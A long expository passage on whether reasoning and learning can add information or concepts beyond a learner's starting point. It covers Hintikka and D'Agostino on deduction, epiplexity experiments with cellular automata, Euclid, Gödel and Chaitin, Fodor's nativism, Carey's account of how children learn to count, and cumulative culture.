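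Carl Hempel accepted this result. He said that a theorem can be psychologically new to us, because we hadn't realised what our postulates implied, but that objectively it adds nothing to them. Hintikka replied that mathematics would then be a kind of therapy for people who can't see what is in front of them. Ludwig Wittgenstein had blamed the problem on our notation, and thought that in a suitable one we could see what follows from what just by looking. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no mechanical method can determine the validity of every argument in the logic of "all" and "some". So no mechanical method can translate every argument into Wittgenstein's notation.

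Hintikka's own answer was to distinguish two kinds of information. Deduction never increases *depth information*, which is Bar-Hillel and Carnap's kind, but it can increase *surface information*, which reasoners can actually calculate. He made an exception for propositional logic, the simpler logic of "and", "or" and "not". Inferences in that logic can be checked by a mechanical method, and he thought they were uninformative.

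### Reasoners who run out of time

D'Agostino and Floridi (2008) reject that exception in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*. The mechanical method is to write a truth table, with a row for every combination of true and false. Three statements need eight rows, but a hundred need 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion rows a second would take about 40 trillion years. Cleverer methods are often much faster, but most computer scientists believe that no method is fast on every problem.

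D'Agostino gives the example of a hard sudoku, where the digit in a given cell follows from the printed digits by propositional logic alone. Someone offers a player a bet that pays one euro if she names the digit correctly and loses her a million if she gets it wrong. Unless she has time to solve the puzzle first, refusing is plainly sensible. But Bar-Hillel and Carnap's theory implies that refusing is irrational, because on that theory she already has the information.

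D'Agostino and Floridi grade deductions by how much *virtual information* they need, meaning information the reasoner doesn't have but supposes for the sake of argument. Say the herder finds a stray goat. She knows it came from the north pen or the south pen, and that all the goats in both pens belong to her aunt. She supposes it came from the north pen and concludes that it is her aunt's. Then she supposes it came from the south pen and reaches the same conclusion. So the goat is her aunt's, although the herder never finds out which pen it came from.

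This argument needs one level of supposition. Harder arguments need suppositions inside other suppositions, as when a sudoku player tries a 4 in one cell and then has to try a 7 in another. A computer can check whether a conclusion follows without any suppositions in time that grows roughly with the square of the problem's length. D'Agostino and Floridi call only the inferences that need no suppositions uninformative. Each extra level allows more conclusions but takes more work. With no limit on the levels, the reasoner can reach everything that follows in propositional logic.

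This explains why the sudoku player lacks the digit even though she has the clues. It is less convincing about easy steps, because it counts a chain of ten thousand inferences with no suppositions as uninformative, though hardly anyone could follow it in their head. A calculation that is feasible for a computer may also take the herder all winter. It seems better to treat the grading as a measure of one kind of difficulty among several.

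### Epiplexity

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also starts with an observer that has limited computing time. It defines *epiplexity*, short for "epistemic complexity", as the amount of structure that such an observer can learn from data.

Let *X* be the data, and let *T* be the number of steps that the observer can afford. Consider every program *P* that can assign probabilities to the data within that limit. Each has a cost, which is the length of the program, |*P*|, plus the average number of bits still needed to specify the data with its help. If *P*\* is the program with the lowest total cost, then

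*S*ₜ(*X*) = |*P*\*| and *H*ₜ(*X*) = E[log₂ 1/*P*\*(*X*)],

where E means the average. *S*ₜ is the epiplexity, and *H*ₜ is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part of the data that still looks random to this observer. A million coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because there is nothing to learn about them except that they are random. A string that just repeats 01 is low in both.

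Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, that a fixed rule updates step by step. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be on or off in eight combinations, and a rule sets the next state for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The researchers trained language models to predict, from a random row of 64 cells, the row 48 steps later.

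| Rule | Training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The models soon predicted the rows almost perfectly | Low | Low |
| 30 | The models made no progress | Low | High |
| 54 | The models improved slowly and kept improving | High | Medium |

All three rules are equally short, so the bound on Kolmogorov complexity hardly distinguishes them. But rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide, and a model can use them to make predictions. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues let some models work through the intermediate rows one at a time. Above a certain amount of computation, the best model apparently just applied the rule repeatedly, and the measured epiplexity fell sharply. An observer without enough time to do this has to know about the patterns and their collisions as well as the rule.

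The order of the data also matters, although it doesn't change Shannon's total. The researchers trained some models on chess games with the moves followed by the final position, and others with the final position first. The second task is harder because the model has to work out how the game could have reached that position. This order produced higher epiplexity, and the models trained on it were later better at judging which player was ahead, though no better at chess puzzles.

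Epiplexity can therefore increase through computation alone. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes an alternative measure, predictive V-information, that can increase in the same way. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applies epiplexity to self-play.

*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse if the learner is given the simulator's code. This raises an objection for mathematics, because a mathematician who has the axioms seems to have the equivalent of the code already. But the code helps only a learner who has time to run it. If the herder knows rule 54 but can't work through a million steps, she still has to learn about the travelling patterns to predict the result.

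Epiplexity also has limits as evidence about real learners. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes it as an in-principle quantity that doesn't depend on how anyone actually learns. High epiplexity means there is structure the observer could find, but the observer may never find it, and it may be useless for the task at hand. Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks, since nobody can search through all possible programs. Their proof that it can grow without limit guarantees only very slow growth. The proof also assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved.

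### Euclid's proof

A much older example, about prime numbers, doesn't depend on a new measure of information. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that can be divided exactly only by 1 and itself. Primes get rarer as numbers get larger. They make up 25% of the numbers up to 100, about 17% of those up to 1,000 and about 8% of those up to a million. Someone who only counted them might well suspect that they eventually run out.

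Euclid proved around 300 BC that they don't. In modern notation:

1. Take any finite list of primes, *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ.
2. Multiply them together and add one: *N* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ + 1.
3. Dividing *N* by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them divides *N* exactly.
4. Some prime does divide *N*. The smallest divisor of *N* above 1 must be prime, because if a smaller number above 1 divided it, that number would divide *N* too.
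5. So there is a prime that isn't on the list.

If the list is 2, 3 and 5, then *N* is 2 × 3 × 5 + 1 = 31, a new prime. *N* doesn't have to be prime itself. For the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, *N* is 30,031, which is 59 × 509, and neither of those primes is on the list. Since every finite list leaves out a prime, there is no largest prime.

Someone can know how to multiply and divide, and know what a prime is, without knowing whether there is a largest prime. After following the proof, they know there isn't one. The proof uses no observations as evidence, and observation couldn't have settled the question, because nobody can check every number.

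People who know the definition of a prime often don't know the result. A defender of the closed-system version can answer that the definition already contained the result, but this is true only in the sense that a learner could work it out from the definition.

### Mathematicians in a locked building

Thinking alone can add more than a single proof. In a post on the online forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians shut in a building with plenty of paper, who will come out knowing more mathematics than when they went in.

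The paper extends their memory, so they can use on Friday what they proved on Monday. Reading it gives them no information from outside, because everything on it came from someone in the building.

Something close to this happened to Jean-Victor Poncelet, a young French engineer who was a prisoner of war in the Russian city of Saratov from 1813 to 1814. Without any mathematics books, he reconstructed what he could remember of his studies, then found new results about which properties of a figure are preserved in its shadow. These results became the basis of his 1822 treatise, which helped found projective geometry. He had learned a great deal of mathematics in Paris before his capture, but the new results went beyond that starting knowledge.

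The people in the building also need to catch their own mistakes. A proof is usually easier to check than to find, and they can check each other's, but they may all miss the same error. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring countries have to differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a gap. He found it by reasoning, without needing to look at any real maps.

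Mathematics developed in much closer contact with the world than Byrnes's building allows. People counted animals and measured fields before anyone proved theorems about numbers and triangles. Archimedes found the area of a piece of a parabola by imagining its slices balanced on a lever, and later proved the result geometrically. Pascal and Fermat worked out much of the early theory of probability in 1654 because of a question about gambling. So the history of mathematics as a whole is poor evidence about learners who have never observed anything.

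Philosophers have disagreed about what this contact with the world contributed. Mill thought that mathematics rests on experience, while Immanuel Kant thought that some mathematical judgments extend our knowledge without depending on experience. The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers active in the 1920s and 1930s, rejected both views. Its members held that only experience can add information, so, as D'Agostino explains, they had to conclude that mathematics contains no information.

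A question can come from experience even when reasoning alone justifies its answer. Gamblers gave Pascal and Fermat a problem, but the solution didn't depend on how any real game turned out. The herders in the dark can find the sum of seven and five by counting on from seven, but they can't find out there whether addition applies to a particular kind of thing. It applies to goats, as long as none are born or die in the meantime. It doesn't always apply to the volumes of liquids that mix, since a litre of water and a litre of alcohol make slightly less than two litres. Mill is right that people need experience to know this, but it is knowledge about liquids rather than about arithmetic.

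In everyday life, thinking and observation usually work together. *Learning Ex Nihilo* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2020) describes a man called Herman who is lying beside a campfire when he sees a light gliding across the sky. It is silent and moves too quickly to be a high-flying jet, and if alien spacecraft were this common, newspapers would be reporting them. He concludes that the light is a satellite, and that there must be many more, since he is seeing the sky from only one spot. He inferred a lot from a few observations, but he could not have worked out that a satellite was passing overhead if he had stayed in his tent.

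### What thinking can't settle

Thinking alone cannot establish some facts because nothing in the learner's starting knowledge determines them. One example is the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of the electromagnetic force. Physicists can write down consistent equations with many different values for it, so they have to measure it. In 1929 the astronomer Arthur Eddington argued from theory that its inverse had to be exactly 136. When measurements favoured a value nearer 137, he revised his argument to give 137. The modern value is about 137.036. A better theory may one day determine the number, but physicists would still need observations to learn whether that theory describes the world. The data processing inequality applies fully here, as it does to the goats in the far valley.

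In 1931 Kurt Gödel found a limit on what formal systems can prove. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of proof that a machine could check. Let *F* be any consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic. Gödel showed how to write a sentence *G*, about whole numbers, that is true exactly when *F* has no proof of *G*. If *F* had a proof of *G*, then *F* could also prove that this proof exists, which amounts to proving that *G* is false. *F* would then contradict itself. Since *F* is consistent, it has no proof of *G*, and *G* is therefore true.

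People who trust *F* can follow this reasoning, accept *G* and add it as a new axiom. But the enlarged system has an unprovable sentence of its own, and so does every later one. Gödel's theorem therefore limits any fixed set of axioms. It is less clear whether it limits people, since they can adopt new axioms. But they need a reason to adopt them other than a proof from the old ones. Gödel also proved that *F* can't prove its own consistency, so their trust in *F* has to come from outside *F*.

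A well-known open case is the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Gödel showed that the usual axioms cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed that they cannot prove it, assuming the axioms are consistent. The mathematicians in the locked building could never settle the hypothesis from those axioms, but they could discover that it can't be settled that way.

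Gregory Chaitin found a similar limit for Kolmogorov complexity. For any consistent formal system there is a number *L* such that the system can't prove of any particular string that its complexity is greater than *L*. Suppose a program searches all the system's proofs for one showing that some string has a complexity above a million bits, and then prints that string. The program might be about 5,000 bits long, including the axioms and the number one million. If it found such a proof, it would print a string whose complexity was supposedly over a million bits, even though the program itself is a 5,000-bit description of that string. So a consistent system contains no such proof.

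Finzi and colleagues note that *L* is often no more than a few thousand, although nearly all long strings are far more complex than that. If someone records a million coin tosses, the chance that any program can shorten the record by even twenty bits is less than one in a million. They can be almost certain that the string's complexity is close to a million, but they can't prove it for that particular string.

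Chaitin compared this to weights, saying that ten pounds of axioms can't yield a twenty-pound theorem. The comparison fits theorems about complexity, but short axioms can still yield a lot of mathematics. The usual axioms of arithmetic fit on one page, and infinitely many theorems follow from them, including Euclid's.

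## Can a learner gain concepts it could not express before?

Euclid's proof answers a question that people could already ask. According to the expressive-power version of the impossibility argument, learners who lack the concepts to ask a question can never acquire those concepts. Jerry Fodor defended this claim, with some changes, from 1975 to 2008.

### Fodor's argument

Fodor illustrated his argument with a type of psychology experiment, which Laurence and Margolis (2002) describe in *Radical Concept Nativism*. An experimenter shows someone a series of cards, asks whether each one is "flurg", a made-up word, and tells her whether she was right. She first guesses that "flurg" means "circular", but then hears that a red circle isn't flurg. After more cards she decides that it means "green", and from then on sorts every card correctly.

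She has learned what "flurg" means. But she couldn't have tested the guess that flurg cards are green unless she could already think of cards as green, so she has only learned a new word for an old concept. Fodor thought that all concept learning would have this problem:

1. To learn a concept, a learner has to form hypotheses about what it applies to and test them against experience.
2. To test a hypothesis, the learner has to be able to express it.
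3. A learner who can express the right hypothesis can already think the thought that the concept is needed for.
4. So the learner already had the concept.

At first Fodor allowed an exception for concepts that combine others. Someone who has the concepts *green* and *triangular* can combine them into *green or triangular* and see whether that fits the cards. If most concepts were combinations, people could build them from a small inborn stock of *primitives*, concepts with no simpler parts.

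Fodor argued that most concepts aren't combinations of simpler ones, because hardly any ordinary word has a definition. He tried to define the verb "paint". It can't just mean "cover with paint", because a paint factory that explodes and covers bystanders with paint hasn't painted them. Adding that a person must do the covering isn't enough, since someone who kicks over a bucket of paint and covers his shoes hasn't painted them. Adding that the person must do it on purpose isn't enough either, because Michelangelo deliberately covered the Sistine Chapel ceiling with paint, but he was painting a picture on the ceiling, not painting the ceiling. Fodor concluded that nearly every concept with its own word is inborn, including *carburettor*. He estimated that the Oxford English Dictionary has about half a million such words. His view is an extreme form of *concept nativism*.

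He used a different example in his contribution to the 1975 debate between Piaget and Chomsky, published in 1980. Piaget believed that children pass through stages, each with a more powerful logic than the last. Fodor imagined a child who starts with only "and", "or" and "not", and needs to learn "all". The child has to find out when sentences such as "all goats are white" are true, so it has to complete this hypothesis:

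"All goats are white" is true if and only if …

If there are three goats called Ash, Bell and Cob, the child could try to complete the hypothesis with "Ash is white and Bell is white and Cob is white". But if someone buys a black goat called Dot, that sentence is still true while "all goats are white" is false. A longer list would have the same problem. The child can complete the hypothesis correctly only with something that means "all", which is what it was trying to learn. So if children move from the weaker logic to the stronger one, Fodor argued, they don't do it by learning, though they might do it by maturing, in the same way that they grow taller.

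In *LOT 2: The Language of Thought Revisited* (2008), Fodor extended the argument to concepts that combine other concepts, which he had previously exempted, as Margolis and Laurence (2011) explain in *Learning Matters*. To test whether the flurg cards are the ones that are green or triangular, a learner has to think of them as green or triangular, so Fodor now said she must already have that concept too. He also claimed to know this *a priori*, without evidence about which words have definitions. But he no longer inferred that unlearned concepts are inborn. A concept might arise through some biological process that involves no reasoning, as it would if someone acquired it by swallowing a pill.

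### Three ways to avoid the circle

Margolis and Laurence answer the 2008 argument with the example of a woman who misses the class on a Scottish country dance called Maxwell's Rant. She watches the other dancers and tries to remember the eight moves. After several corrections, she realises that she has left out only one, just before the end. She then works out the whole sequence and holds it in mind for the first time. She did all her testing before she had the complete concept, so she didn't need it for the testing. This is a good answer for concepts made by combining others, but she already had a concept of each move, so it doesn't show that anyone can learn a primitive concept.

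In *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, Deigan (2021) finds a different gap in Fodor's argument. Fodor assumes that anyone who thinks a thought was already able to think it. Suppose a woman reaches into a bag of 10,000 numbered balls and happens to draw number 58. She didn't have the ability to draw that ball, because she couldn't have done it on request. Similarly, a learner who generates hypotheses at random might come up with one that she had no ability to think of, test it, and end up able to think it whenever she likes. Many psychologists believe that people do search partly at random, since considering every hypothesis would take far too long.

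But number 58 was in the bag from the start, so a follower of Fodor can say that the learner's mind could already produce the hypothesis.

Susan Carey denies that all learning is hypothesis testing. *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* uses the example of the indigo bunting, a North American songbird that migrates by the stars. As a nestling, it watches the night sky turn and stores the pattern of stars around the point that stays still, which is north. Nestlings raised in a planetarium whose sky turned around a different point later took that point for north. Carey points out that the birds' brains work out a single answer rather than choosing between hypotheses, and that nothing in a newly hatched bunting represents the North Star. She thinks that people gain many concepts almost as easily. Someone who sees a kangaroo for the first time can form the concept of *that kind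 of animal* without defining it using older concepts.

Cain (2013), in *Learning, Concept Acquisition and Psychological Essentialism*, accepts that a learner could gain a primitive concept in this way but doubts that children usually do. Suppose a child points at some milk and thinks "that kind of stuff". She might mean anything with the same chemistry, or only what animals produce to feed their young. Cain argues that if intelligent reptiles on another planet made an identical liquid in a laboratory, it wouldn't be milk, and that the child can't learn this from what she has seen. This is a problem if her concept has to match an adult's exactly, but it could start out vaguer and become more precise later. Either way, she can now think about something she couldn't think about before.

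### How children learn to count

Carey's best-known example is counting, which the herders in the running example could do from the start. Carey tries to explain how people learn to do it.

According to *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts*, infants have at least two ways of representing number, and neither is good enough for counting. The first is approximate. Seven-month-olds notice when a display changes from eight dots to sixteen, but not from eight to twelve. The second is exact but stops at three. In one experiment, ten- to fourteen-month-olds watched objects go into a box that they could reach into but not see into. They reached for exactly three when three went in, but when four went in and they got one back, they didn't keep searching for the rest. The babies therefore had no way to represent exactly seven.

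At about the age of two, children in the United States learn to recite "one, two, three, four" and to touch one object for each word. At first the words mean little more than "eeny, meeny, miney, mo". Carey calls them *placeholders*, symbols that initially get their meaning only from their relations to each other. Over the next year and a half, children work out what the words mean in a regular order:

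| Stage | Approximate age | What the child does when asked for some pennies |
|---|---|---|
| One-knower | From 2 | Gives one for "one", and a handful for any other number |
| Two-knower | From about 2½ | Gives one or two correctly, and a handful for anything more |
| Three-knower, then often four-knower | Around 3 | Gives up to three or four correctly |
| Counter | About 3½ | Counts out any number in the list she knows |

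Children who reach the last stage learn more than another number word. When a child hands over the wrong number of objects, an experimenter can ask her to count them and fix the mistake. Children at the last stage add objects if there are too few and take some away if there are too many. Children at earlier stages nearly always add more, even if they were asked for four and have just counted six.

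Carey explains the change as follows:

1. The child knows what "one", "two" and "three" mean, because she can keep track of that many objects without counting.
2. Separately, she knows the list of number words by heart.
3. She notices that when she counts three crackers, she finishes on "three", the word she would have used for them anyway.
4. She sees a similarity between two kinds of order. Each word in the list comes after another, and each set of crackers is one cracker larger than another.
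5. She infers that if a number word means *n*, the next word means *n* + 1.

She can now work out that "five" means one more than four, although neither of her inborn systems can represent exactly five. Carey calls this process *Quinean bootstrapping*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

Children who speak Chinese or Japanese, which don't distinguish singular from plural as English does, learn the count list as early as English-speaking children but become one-knowers several months later. This suggests that grammar helps children learn the first few number words. The Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no counting words, represent small numbers exactly and larger ones only approximately. A nativist could answer that the Pirahã have concepts of larger exact numbers but no words for them.

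Less expected evidence comes from Alex, a parrot who had learned to say how many objects were in a set, up to six. In an experiment Carey describes, she and Irene Pepperberg first taught him to name the written numerals 7 and 8. He then learned that 7 is bigger than 6 and that 8 is bigger than 7, but nobody showed him seven or eight objects with those words. When first asked how many objects were in a set of seven, he answered "seven". In another test, he had to pick out the set of seven or eight from among three sets, and he got eleven out of twelve right. Alex was only one bird, with thirty years of training, but he had apparently gone beyond what he was taught.

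More recent experiments make the fifth step look less like a sudden insight. In 2012 Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner found that many children who could count out a set correctly didn't know which number word applied after someone added one object. Later work by Barner and colleagues suggests that children don't apply the rule to all numbers until about age six. Children may learn to count correctly years before they understand why counting works.

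### Zero, debts and the square root of two

Mathematicians have also used symbols before anyone could say what they meant. By about 300 BC, Babylonian scribes had a sign for an empty column, like the 0 in 305, but it did not stand for a number. In 628 the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta gave rules for calculating with zero and with negative numbers, which he called debts. He said that the product of two debts is a fortune (a positive number), but also that zero divided by zero is zero, which mathematicians no longer accept.

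It is hard to see what multiplying two debts could mean. But anyone who wants the new numbers to follow the same rules as the old ones has no choice about the answer:

0 = (−1) × 0 = (−1) × (1 + (−1)) = (−1) × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = −1 + (−1) × (−1).

So (−1) × (−1) has to be 1. Mathematicians could work this out without knowing what a negative number is, and some remained unhappy about it. In 1758 the English mathematician Francis Maseres was still trying to remove negative numbers from algebra.

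The Greeks knew that no fraction equals the square root of two, the length of the diagonal of a square with sides of length one. They treated it as a length rather than a number. In 1872 Richard Dedekind gave a definition of it as a number. He divided the fractions into two groups, one containing every positive fraction whose square is more than two and the other containing the rest. No fraction lies at the division between the groups, and Dedekind defined √2 as the division itself.

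Dedekind's definition of irrational numbers supports the nativist reply that people could have expressed these numbers all along, since he needed only fractions and the idea of a set. Similarly, mathematicians can define −2 as the pair (3, 5), meaning "three minus five". But people were using both kinds of number long before these definitions existed, and set theory was itself new in the nineteenth century.

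### Objections to Carey

Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield (2006) objected in *Giving the Boot to the Bootstrap* that the child's evidence doesn't determine what she should conclude. Suppose she has never counted beyond ten. The next word might be "eleven", or the list might start again, as the hours do on a clock, so that eleven goats are "one" and twelve are "two". Everything she has counted fits both possibilities. If she settles on the ordinary numbers, the critics argue, she must already have had some idea of them.

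Carey replies that at this stage the child understands only the words in her short list. The child learns later that there is no highest number. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that a child gets all the whole numbers from a single inference, a claim Carey says she doesn't make.

The problem is also much more general, because all learners have to favour some conclusions over others that fit the same evidence. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before some future date and finds it green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but nobody expects emeralds first examined after that date to be blue. A teacher can't remove the need to favour some conclusions. If a trader counts up to a hundred for the herders, the herders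 could still conclude that the list starts again at a hundred and one.

Rips and Susan Hespos also objected that if a child can get from her old concepts to the new ones, some rule must lead from one to the other, and that rule would be a translation. In *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping*, Carey answers that bootstrapping builds a new language and does not translate into an old one. That distinction is fair, because a rule can lead from one thing to another without being a translation, as a recipe leads from flour to bread.

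In *Innate and Learned*, Rey (2014) argues that bootstrapping assumes what it is supposed to explain. The child can't use an analogy between the list and the sets unless she understands it, and to understand it she must already be able to express the idea of "one more". Carey answers that the child only has to notice that taking two crackers from three leaves one, and that taking one from two also leaves one. Infants can already do this with small sets. The idea that *every* number has a next one goes far beyond these two cases.

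Rey also distinguishes what a mind could in principle express from what it can actually use in thought. He accepts that learning increases the second, but thinks it doesn't change the first. Carey thinks only the second is worth arguing about. But nobody yet knows what logic infants are born with, and she concedes that if it turned out to be strong enough to express arithmetic, she would withdraw her claim that learning to count increases expressive power.

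Jacob Beck defends her in *Can Bootstrapping Explain Concept Learning?* (2017). Critics had objected that she never clearly explained how a meaningless symbol gets its meaning, and that any explanation would have to be circular. Beck answers that symbols can gain meaning from constraints on how people use them, even if nobody has a thought expressing those constraints. For example, a child who touches each cracker once, saying the next counting word each time, will always finish on the same word for sets of the same size. The child can follow this routine without being able to describe it. Brahmagupta's debts fit this account well, because the ordinary rules of arithmetic determined how to multiply them before anyone had a good definition.

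Nativists have new arguments too. In *Number Nativism* (2025), Sam Clarke argues that people may be born able to represent exact numbers. According to one theory of how children learn grammar, a child who knows *N* words will accept a rule, such as adding "-ed" for the past tense, only if it has no more than *N* / ln *N* exceptions. For nine words the limit is about 4.1. When experimenters taught children nine words of an invented language, the children extended the rule to new words if there were four exceptions but not if there were six. Clarke finds it hard to see how children could be sensitive to such a limit unless their minds represent exact numbers. That is possible, but a process can respond to number without giving the child a concept she can think with, just as a vending machine responds to the number of coins in it without having a concept of number.

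### A computer that works out how to count

Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman (2012) wrote a computer model that learns to count the way Fodor described, by testing hypotheses it can already express. Carey reports that it starts with the ordered list of number words, the ability to recognise sets of one to four, and some general logical operations. These include "if … then", removing an object from a set, and *recursion*, which lets a procedure use itself as one of its steps. The training data are sets of up to ten objects, each paired with the correct number word. The model favours shorter hypotheses and applies an extra penalty to those that use recursion.

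After considering more than 11,000 hypotheses, it finds this one:

- If the set contains one object, say "one".
- Otherwise, remove an object, find the word for what is left, and say the next word in the list.

To name a set of three, the model removes one object, leaving two, then another, leaving one. It has the word "one" for a single object, so the word for two objects is "two", and the word for three is "three". Before it learns this procedure, the model goes through the same stages as children, from one-knower to three- or four-knower.

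The model also suggests an answer to the objection about lists that start again. It can represent a hypothesis on which the count returns to "one" after "five", but this hypothesis needs an extra condition, which makes it longer, and the model favors shorter hypotheses. The first example of a set of six paired with the word "six" also counts against it. If the list starts again at a number larger than any in the model's data, only the preference for shorter hypotheses helps.

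Carey doubts that children learn this way. The researchers chose fifteen useful primitives for the model, and if they had included everything a three-year-old can think about, the number of hypotheses would have grown enormously. Children also seem to use the meaning of "two" and "three" to work out how counting works, whereas the model could in principle skip those stages. These are good reasons to doubt the model as an account of how children learn, but it can still test Fodor's argument because it meets his conditions. The model could express the counting procedure from the beginning, but it couldn't count until it found that procedure among thousands of wrong ones.

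### Why expressive power can be cheap

A system needs surprisingly little to be able to express a great deal. In the 1920s the logician Moses Schönfinkel described a language in which two primitives, now called K and S, are enough. Each one is a rule for rearranging symbols:

K *x* *y* = *x*

S *x* *y* *z* = *x* *z* (*y* *z*)

K keeps the first of two things and throws away the second. S gives *z* to both *x* and *y*, then gives the second result to the first. Other operations are combinations of these. For example, "leave it as it is" is S K K, since

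S K K *x* = K *x* (K *x*) = *x*.

Numbers are combinations too. One standard method treats the number seven as the instruction "do it seven times". Adding five means doing it five more times, which makes twelve. The herders' arithmetic can therefore be expressed in a language whose two primitives have nothing to do with goats or numbers. So can every other function a computer can calculate. Languages with this property are called *universal*, and they are not rare. Rule 110, one of the 256 elementary cellular automata, is also universal.

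A learner that starts with K and S can already express every computable function, so Fodor is right that it can never increase its expressive power over them. But being able to express a function is far weaker than knowing it, and this learner doesn't know any arithmetic. About five million expressions contain ten primitives, and about 1.9 quadrillion contain twenty. Hardly any of them do anything useful, and nothing in K or S indicates which ones perform addition. The learner is like Rule and Piantadosi's plain word processor, which can display *The Hobbit* if somebody types it.

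Fodor's example of the child learning "all" depends on a very weak starting language, since "and", "or" and "not" don't form a universal language. A learner that started with K and S, which do form one, could build a procedure that follows the rules for "all", such as the rule that leads from "all goats are white" and "Dot is a goat" to "Dot is white". If having the concept means reasoning correctly with it, this learner could gain the concept without ever completing Fodor's hypothesis. Fodor rejected that view. He thought a concept's meaning depends on how it is connected to things in the world.

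He has a point about some concepts, because no arrangement of K and S is about kangaroos unless something, such as an eye or a camera, connects it to kangaroos. A universal language also needs unlimited memory to express every computation, and nobody has shown that infants think in one. But people follow step-by-step instructions and write down intermediate results, which is enough to carry out any computation if they have enough paper.

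### Where would inborn concepts come from?

If concepts are inborn, evolution must have produced them. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that evolution couldn't have given people an inborn concept of a carburettor, because it would have had to anticipate every future invention. Laurence and Margolis think this is a weak reply to Fodor because it doesn't identify the mistake in his argument. They compare it to answering Zeno, who argued that motion is impossible, by pointing out that people cross rooms.

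They are right that Putnam doesn't solve Fodor's puzzle. But evolution raises a separate problem for anyone who uses the puzzle to argue that nothing can go beyond its starting point. The earliest living things had no concepts and some of their descendants do, so concepts arose without a teacher in a lineage that began with none. Fodor can accept this, because he denied only that *learning* produces new concepts. He would then have to admit that expressive power can grow from nothing by some other means.

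Evolution is a plausible source for some concepts. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, Carey argues that people are born able to represent objects, agents and approximate numbers, and notes that newly hatched chicks can represent objects too. An animal that keeps track of objects has an obvious advantage. But being ready to think about carburettors gave our ancestors no advantage, because carburettors were not invented until the nineteenth century. A nativist could say that the concept is a by-product of something more general. If that is an ability to build new concepts, the concept of a carburettor is inborn only in the sense that people are born able to build it. If the concept was there ready-made, it matched a later invention by luck, and the same luck would have had to occur for thousands of other inventions.

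The indigo bunting shows how evolution can produce animals that cope with change, even though it has no foresight. The Earth's axis wobbles in a cycle of about 26,000 years, so the star that marks north keeps changing. An inborn picture of the present North Star would eventually send the birds the wrong way. Instead, they evolved a way to find north by watching the sky, which still works when a different star marks north.

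## Why do groups build up knowledge that no individual could work out?

The engineers who built the first carburettors already had petrol, pumps, accurately cut metal and the idea of an engine. None of them could have invented all of this in one lifetime, but earlier people had invented most of it and passed it on. The carburettor is a product of cumulative culture, the build-up of improvements over generations.

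Cumulative culture explains how the teaching version of the impossibility argument can seem right about individuals and still be wrong about humanity. Almost everything an engineer knows came from someone who already knew it. But if learners pass on slightly more than their teachers taught them, the last people in a long line of teachers and learners will know far more than the first, and no one will have needed a teacher from later in the line.

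### The ratchet

The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared this process to a ratchet, a toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn forwards but not back. *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information* describes the *ratchet effect* as the accumulation of beneficial modifications over time. Suppose a herder starts tying a knot in a cord for every ten goats to keep count of a large herd. Her son copies the cord and uses a different colour for each pen. His daughter learns about coloured cords as a child, so she has time to work out how to use them to record debts. The neighbours notice that this family wins every dispute about debts, and start copying their cords.

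Copying preserves what earlier herders achieved, and variation adds to it, as it did when the first herder found her sums by trial and error. Neighbours then choose whom to copy, and their choices spread only the useful changes.

How much a group knows depends heavily on how well each generation copies the last. Suppose each generation invents two new techniques and forgets a tenth of the ones it inherited. The number of techniques *K* stops growing when losses equal gains, so 0.1*K* = 2 and *K* = 20. If each generation forgets only a hundredth, *K* levels off at 200, which is ten times as many techniques with no increase in inventiveness.

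How closely people need to watch each other depends on what they are copying. In the basket-making experiment in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, teaching was useful, but people also improved their baskets without it. Someone who finds a discarded basket can often work out from its shape how to make another. A finished knot reveals less about how it was made. *Using Experimental Research Designs to Explore the Scope of Cumulative Culture* describes an experiment in which some people saw only the finished knot, others also had pictures of the steps, and others also had a partner who could already tie it. The partner helped only with the most complicated knots.

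Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich gave the best-known account of how people choose whom to copy. They treat culture as a second system of inheritance alongside genes. A young hunter usually can't tell why one man brings home more meat than the others, so he does well to copy everything about that man, including his arrows, his poison and the hour he sets out. Some of this will be irrelevant, but he gets the useful parts without needing to know which they are.

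One of Henrich's examples is bitter manioc, a root that many people in the Amazon eat every day, although it contains compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in Colombia scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling the root would be enough to remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but the cyanide that remained would do harm that appears only after years. A woman who tested which steps she could skip would probably conclude that she could skip most of them, and would slowly poison her family. The Portuguese took manioc to Africa without the Amazonian methods, and some Africans still suffer from cyanide poisoning about four centuries later.

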